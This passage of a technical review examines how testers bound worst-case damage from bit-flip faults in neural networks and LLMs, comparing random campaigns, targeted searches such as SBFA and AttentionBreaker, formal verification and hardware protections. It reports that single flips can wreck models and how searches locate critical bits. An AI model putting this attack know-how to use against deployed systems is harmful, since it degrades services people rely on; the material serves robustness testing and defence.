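Together these imply that *M*(1) is small. The third premise is reasonable if harmful faults are common, but it fails if they are rare.

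After 299 uniform random draws, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of faults are worse than the worst one in the sample. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three. The probability that all 299 draws miss the most harmful 1% of faults is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If at least one draw lands in that group, no more than 1% of faults can be worse than the worst one drawn.

Unlike with the rule of three, the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold for critical faults beforehand. The calculation is also valid for any distribution of damage.

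| Random injections | Share of faults that may be worse than the worst seen | Number of such faults in ResNet-20 | Number in Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 172,000 | 110 billion |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 17,000 | 11 billion |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1,700 | 1.1 billion |

Finding the single worst fault is far harder. A random sample of *n* faults from a population of *N* includes it with probability *n*/*N*, so a 95% chance of including it requires sampling 95% of the population, or 16.3 million injections for ResNet-20. A sample of 299 would include the worst fault in about one of every 57,000 campaigns.

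Hydrologists estimate floods larger than any on record by fitting a curve to the largest recorded floods. The same method works for faults only if the worst ones continue the trend of the ordinary ones. If Qwen2.5-7B has about 115 critical bits, as the collapses in the previous section suggest, only about one in 45,000 campaigns of 10,000 single flips would include any of them, so nearly every fitted curve would be based entirely on flips that had almost no effect.

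There are far too many possible sets of faults for random testing to establish the worst case. Rakin and colleagues ruined ResNet-18's accuracy with a median of 13 flips among 93.5 million bits, and there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 of those bits. If a tester tried 299 random sets and none did harm, about 10⁹² sets could still be worse than the worst one tried.

*Invisible Hands* (2025) clearly states the second premise, that "randomly corrupting any bit does not disrupt LLM performance". This can be true only of typical bits, because the paper then describes a search for bits whose corruption does disrupt performance. Whether the premise holds also depends on the number format, since one random flip of a top exponent bit ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B.

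### When the best search finds nothing

The argument from a targeted campaign has a similar structure:

1. The tester searched for the most damaging set of at most *k* faults.
2. The best set found did little damage.
3. If a much more damaging set existed, the search would have found it.

If a search finds a set *S* with damage *D*(*S*), then *M*(*k*) is at least *D*(*S*), and anyone can confirm this by injecting the same faults. An unsuccessful search shows only that *M*(*k*) is at least the small amount of damage it found, and sets no upper limit. If a search finds ten flips that wreck a model, at most ten are needed, and a better search may find a smaller set.

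The third premise would hold if the tester could prove that every skipped candidate was harmless. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) come close to such a proof for their score but not for the damage. They score each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that one bit flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. They then flip the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time and measure accuracy on 100 test questions.

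To save time, the program goes through each layer's weights in descending order of gradient. It stops when the gradient times the layer's full range falls below the 100th-best score so far, since no later weight in that layer can score high enough to enter the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569, and the whole search took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. The search still finds the 100 highest scores, but the score is a first-order estimate, so a very damaging flip in a weight with a near-zero gradient may never be tested.

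### Flip counts fall as searches improve

*AttentionBreaker* (Das et al., 2025) used three bit flips to reduce an 8-bit Llama 3 8B Instruct from 67.3% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guo and colleagues reported the same collapse with a single flip.

The two results may involve slightly different models or faults. Guo and colleagues call the model Llama 3 in their table but Llama 3.1 in the caption and text. It is probably Llama 3, because their search found 39 critical bits in this model on MMLU, compared with four in a separate test of Llama 3.1 in the same format. They also allowed flips in the few parameters that an 8-bit model keeps in 16-bit format, so the damaging bit may have been one that Das et al. never considered. However, when they allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of Llama 3.1, one flip again reduced accuracy to zero, so the wider choice of bits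 is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Guo and colleagues also ran their own version of progressive bit search on the same models, with the same limit on the size of each change, so these comparisons are fairer. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive.

| Model and format | Test | Progressive bit search: flips, final accuracy | SBFA: flips, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
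| Llama 3 8B, mostly 8-bit | MMLU | 7 flips, 7% | 1 flip, 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, mostly 8-bit | SST-2 | 31 flips, 0% | 1 flip, 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, mostly 8-bit | MMLU | 2 flips, 23% | 1 flip, 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, mostly 8-bit | SST-2 | 1 flip, 0% | 1 flip, 0% |
| Qwen-1.8B, 32-bit | SST-2 | 13 flips, 1% | 1 flip, 0% |

Each entry is the best of three runs. Using only the best run would exaggerate how reliably a search succeeds, but it is fair when reporting a minimum for *M*(*k*), because one successful run is enough to establish it.

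According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier gradient search flipped 500 bits in Qwen-1.8B and left its SST-2 accuracy at 94%, which misled other researchers into thinking that language models tolerate such attacks. The search flipped only sign bits, so its result may still be right for those bits but doesn't extend to the other 31 bits of each weight.

SBFA also failed in three of 14 tests restricted to 8-bit weights, where it found no single flip that brought accuracy below chance. Two of those three failures were on Gemma 3 12B, where reaching that level took five flips on MMLU and seven on SST-2. When the search also covered the model's 16-bit parameters, it found 22 critical bits for MMLU and six for SST-2.

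Guo and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B is more robust in 8-bit than in 16-bit format because their search found three critical bits in the 8-bit model and 15 in the 16-bit model. Since the program tries only 100 candidates at a time, both counts are minimums. The 8-bit model may have fewer critical bits, or its critical bits may just rank lower.

### Five selectors on three models

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, show how much the result can depend on the search. They used five selectors: progressive bit search, AttentionBreaker, the search from *Invisible Hands*, Deep Neural Lesion and its one-pass variant. With each selector, they chose 64 bits in each of three language models.

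The researchers tested each bit flip separately. They converted the affected weight matrix to 8-bit integers, flipped the bit, converted the matrix back to 16-bit format and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured perplexity on 128 passages of text and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions. The first number in each cell below is how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, and the second is how many cut accuracy by at least half.

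| Selector | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 61 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 62 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 44 |
| Deep Neural Lesion, one-pass | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Deep Neural Lesion | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

AttentionBreaker was by far the best selector on Mistral-7B, where 62 of the 64 bits it chose were highly damaging. On Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits it chose removed even a tenth of the accuracy. A tester who relied on it would have called Gemma-2-2B resilient to single flips, but progressive bit search found three highly damaging bits in that model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models differ because some have more extreme activations than others, but they haven't tested this.

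The contrast between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B is partly due to the threshold, which is a loss of half the model's accuracy. For 60 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, the model's most likely next word was not one of the four answer letters at least 90% of the time. Yet the model kept more than half of its accuracy for nearly all of these bits, which is possible only if the scoring compares the four letters and ignores other words. Under that scoring, a ruined model still gets about 25% by chance. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1%, so falling to chance removes only 47% of its accuracy and doesn't reach the threshold. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so the same fall removes 61% and passes it.

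Tests on vision-language models support this reading. Each of these models answers questions about images and contains one of the three language models. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bits in them without searching again. The questions were open-ended, so guessing scored close to zero. Flipping all 64 of AttentionBreaker's bits removed at least half of the accuracy in the models built on Llama-2-7B.

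A search that ranks bit flips by accuracy would also discard some that change the model's behaviour. At least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions but removed less than a tenth of its accuracy.

The study has no random baseline. Flipping the top bits of 64 random weights in each model would have increased the number of trials by a fifth. If none of those flips had done much harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the hit rate of random top-bit flips would have been 4.6%, compared with AttentionBreaker's hit rate of 97% in Mistral-7B. Deep Neural Lesion is only a partial substitute for this baseline, because it flips the sign bits of large weights. In Mistral-7B, 63 of its 64 flips were nearly harmless, which suggests that AttentionBreaker's success came from choosing the right weights. However,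 Deep Neural Lesion searched only the first five blocks.

The comparison also says little about sets, although the five selectors were built to choose bits that do damage together.

The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of critical bits, including those both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one search finds 40 critical bits, another finds 30, and 10 bits are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/10, or 120. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Most searches favour similar weights, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

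### Testing every fault

An exhaustive campaign over single faults, like the 37-day run on ResNet-20, gives *M*(1) exactly for the chosen fault model, test inputs and measure of damage. At the same pace, testing every pair of bits in ResNet-20, including pairs whose flips are harmless individually, would take more than 200,000 years.

### Proving that no flip changes the answer

Formal verification can cover many faults and many inputs with one calculation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present a program called BFAVerifier for networks with 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. The user specifies a range of inputs and the correct answer for them. The program tries to prove that the answer stays correct for every input in the range, whichever parameter is corrupted, with up to a fixed number of flips in that parameter. It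 works in four stages:

1. For each parameter, it lists the values that the allowed flips could produce and encloses them in two ranges, one for positive values and one for negative values.
2. It calculates the possible outputs of each neuron, layer by layer, for all the inputs and all the parameter values in a range at once. If the correct answer always scores highest, the parameter is safe.
3. If the result is too imprecise to tell, it splits the parameter's range in half and tries each half separately.
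4. It passes any remaining parameters to a solver, which works with exact equations for the network. The solver either finds an input and a fault that change the answer or proves that none exist.

For example, one flip can turn an 8-bit weight of 5 into 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. The two ranges are 1 to 69 and the single value −123. Suppose the correct answer leads the next-best one by 3 + 0.02*w*, where *w* is the stored weight. The lead is at least 3.02 in the first range and 0.54 at −123, so no single flip in this weight can change the answer. The first range also contains values that no flip can produce, such as 50. Including them can cause a false alarm, which the later stages resolve, but it can't cause the method to miss a real fault.

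Zhang and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits and networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each task covered one network and one range of inputs, usually with a one-hour time limit. Without faults, every network gave the required answer.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Damaging fault found | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
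| Six small 8-bit digit readers, one flip, single images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit reader with 109,700 parameters | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit reader with 129,900 parameters | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

In the ACAS Xu networks, the first three stages proved between 98% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the property, but in 133 of the 165 tasks the solver found a fault that broke the required property. A random campaign on these networks would have injected mostly harmless faults.

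Zhang and colleagues write that the program verified the absence of attacks in all 2,160 tasks on the small digit-recognition networks, but it found a damaging fault in 69 of the 120 tasks listed in their table. They presumably mean that it reached a definite answer in every task.

The proofs cover only 20 images per digit reader and small variations on them. For a single image, injecting every flip would give the same answer and might be quicker. Verification is more valuable for a range of inputs, because nobody can run every possible variation of an image, but it is also harder. For the 4-bit versions of the two larger digit readers, 15 of 40 tasks ran out of time when the attacker could flip two bits and pixels could vary by the widest margin tested.

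The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure on networks with up to 129,900 parameters. For networks of up to 6.1 million parameters, they tried only the first three stages, on a random selection of parameters. Kimi K3 has over 20 million times as many parameters as the largest network they fully checked.

Allowing faults in two parameters at once would also be difficult, because the network with 129,900 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs of them. The paper leaves how to group these pairs to future work. It excludes 32-bit floating-point networks, arguing that an attacker can almost always compromise them, so testers would learn more from demonstrating attacks.

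### Calculating a failure rate from error sizes

*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) replaces most injections with calculation in image classifiers with 32-bit weights. It analyses one filter at a time. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. The method finds the smallest positive and negative errors that change the network's answer when added to the whole channel, and calculates how large an error each possible bit flip in the filter would cause. The filter's estimated failure rate is the share of flips whose error lies beyond those limits.

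The method took about 46 minutes on one graphics processor to analyse a sample of 10% of ResNet-34's channels, including a similar analysis of activations. Across six networks, it needed 15 to 27 times fewer runs than the data-aware campaign. Its average error per channel, compared with exhaustive injection, was 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues consider an error below one percentage point acceptable, a common target. But the overall failure rates they report are only 1.19% to 2.76%, so the typical error for a channel is nearly as large as some of these rates. The estimates are therefore better suited to finding vulnerable layers than to certifying a low failure rate.

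DeepVigor+ can't put an upper bound on the worst case. An exact failure rate of zero would prove that no single fault is critical, but DeepVigor+ could report zero for a network that has critical faults. It rounds errors to powers of two, ignores errors smaller than about 0.001 and applies the same error across a whole channel, although the real error varies with the activations. It also assumes that once an error is large enough to change the answer, every larger error does so too. Treating all very large errors as critical is cautious, but the other approximations can hide a harmful fault. A true upper bound would require rounding every error in the harmful direction.

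Ahmadilivani and colleagues justify studying single flips partly by citing evidence that tests covering all single-bit faults also cover the vast majority of multiple-bit faults. That evidence supports using single flips to estimate typical behaviour, but the worst set of faults may be in the small minority that those tests don't cover.

### Which faults belong in the maximum

Even an exact value of *M*(*k*) applies only to the faults the tester allowed. Hardware can change this set. Error-correcting memory, the simplest example, commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, repairs any single flip in that group and detects any two. *M*(1) and *M*(2) are then zero if stopping the program counts as harmless.

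Three flips in the same group can escape detection, and the memory may even change a correct bit while trying to repair the error. An 8-bit model with eight billion weights fills a billion groups, so there are about 6 × 10¹³ possible sets of three flips within a single group. Without error correction, the three flips could be anywhere in the model, which gives about 4 × 10³¹ sets. Error correction therefore rules out almost all such sets, but a critical bit may still be in one of the remaining ones, so *M*(3) can stay as high as before. Zhang and colleagues call error correction an effective defence but add that no existing defence guarantees complete protection.

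If random flips were independent, three would almost never occur in the same group. But in real hardware, one particle can disturb several neighbouring cells, and a failing chip can corrupt many bits at once. These clustered errors are the most likely to get past error correction, and a campaign of single or independent flips omits them. Chai and colleagues injected up to eight faults per run into a graphics processor but drew each fault independently, so their runs don't represent clusters either.

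A campaign on stored weights also leaves out faults elsewhere in the computer. Chai and colleagues argue that it misses features of real language-model software, such as the cache of results from earlier tokens. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an attack on GPT-2 that corrupts memory addresses, so that the model reads the wrong block of 128 weights. Accuracy fell from 78% to below 5% within nine such replacements. No single flip in a stored weight has the same effect, so none of the weight campaigns described so far includes this attack in its fault population.

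Physical limits restrict which bits an attacker can flip. In the best-known attack, Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker doesn't fully control how many bits flip or where. The maximum damage over all choices of bits is therefore at least as great as the damage such an attacker could do with the same number of flips.

How much these limits help depends on how many critical bits a model has. Suppose that only 1% of memory cells, scattered at random, can be flipped. If a model has three critical bits, the chance that none of them can be flipped is 0.99³, or 97%. With 115 critical bits, the chance is 0.99¹¹⁵, or 31%. Two models with the same *M*(1) can therefore have very different risks.

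The limit on the number of flips also needs evidence. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to corrupt only one parameter, arguing that attacks on real memory can typically cause just one flip. Karamat and colleagues describe Rowhammer experiments in which between two and 24 flips compromised networks of 11 designs. A proof that covers one corrupted parameter does not apply to such an attack.

A tester can leave out faults that the system would detect. For example, if the system checks that every weight lies within its layer's normal range, the tester can exclude flips that take a weight outside that range. SBFA excludes these flips by limiting the size of each change, and one flip within the normal range still ruined most of the models tested.

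### Why a protected model needs a new search

A search identifies bits to protect, but retesting those bits afterwards shows only that the protection works on them. If the three worst single-bit flips in a model reduce accuracy by 90, 88 and 85 points, protecting the first bit lowers *M*(1), the largest loss from one flip, only from 90 to 88 points.

Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the critical bits they had found were in a single weight matrix, so they excluded that matrix and searched again. They found 18 more critical single-bit flips, most of them in the corresponding matrix of a neighbouring layer.

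Many defences also change which bits are critical. FaR's rewiring, for example, spreads the work of an important weight over connections that previously did little. As Karamat and colleagues point out, this changes the ranking of the weights, so a list made before the rewiring is out of date. Another defence, NeuroPots, adds decoy neurons that rank highly in a search, monitors them, and restores their weights after an attack. An ordinary search would pick the decoys and make the defence look excellent, so a fair test has to let the search avoid them.

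The new search should be at least as thorough as the old one and preferably use several selectors. In the *Rotated Robustness* tests, progressive bit search missed single bits that could wreck unprotected models when flipped, so the protected models may also collapse after fewer flips than that search needed.

BFAVerifier lists every parameter that it could not prove safe. In some networks, these are a tiny share of the total. If engineers keep them in secure storage without changing their values, the proofs for all the other parameters remain valid. The guarantee applies only to the inputs covered by the proofs and to faults in one parameter at a time. If the engineers retrain the network or change its number format, they have to repeat the analysis.
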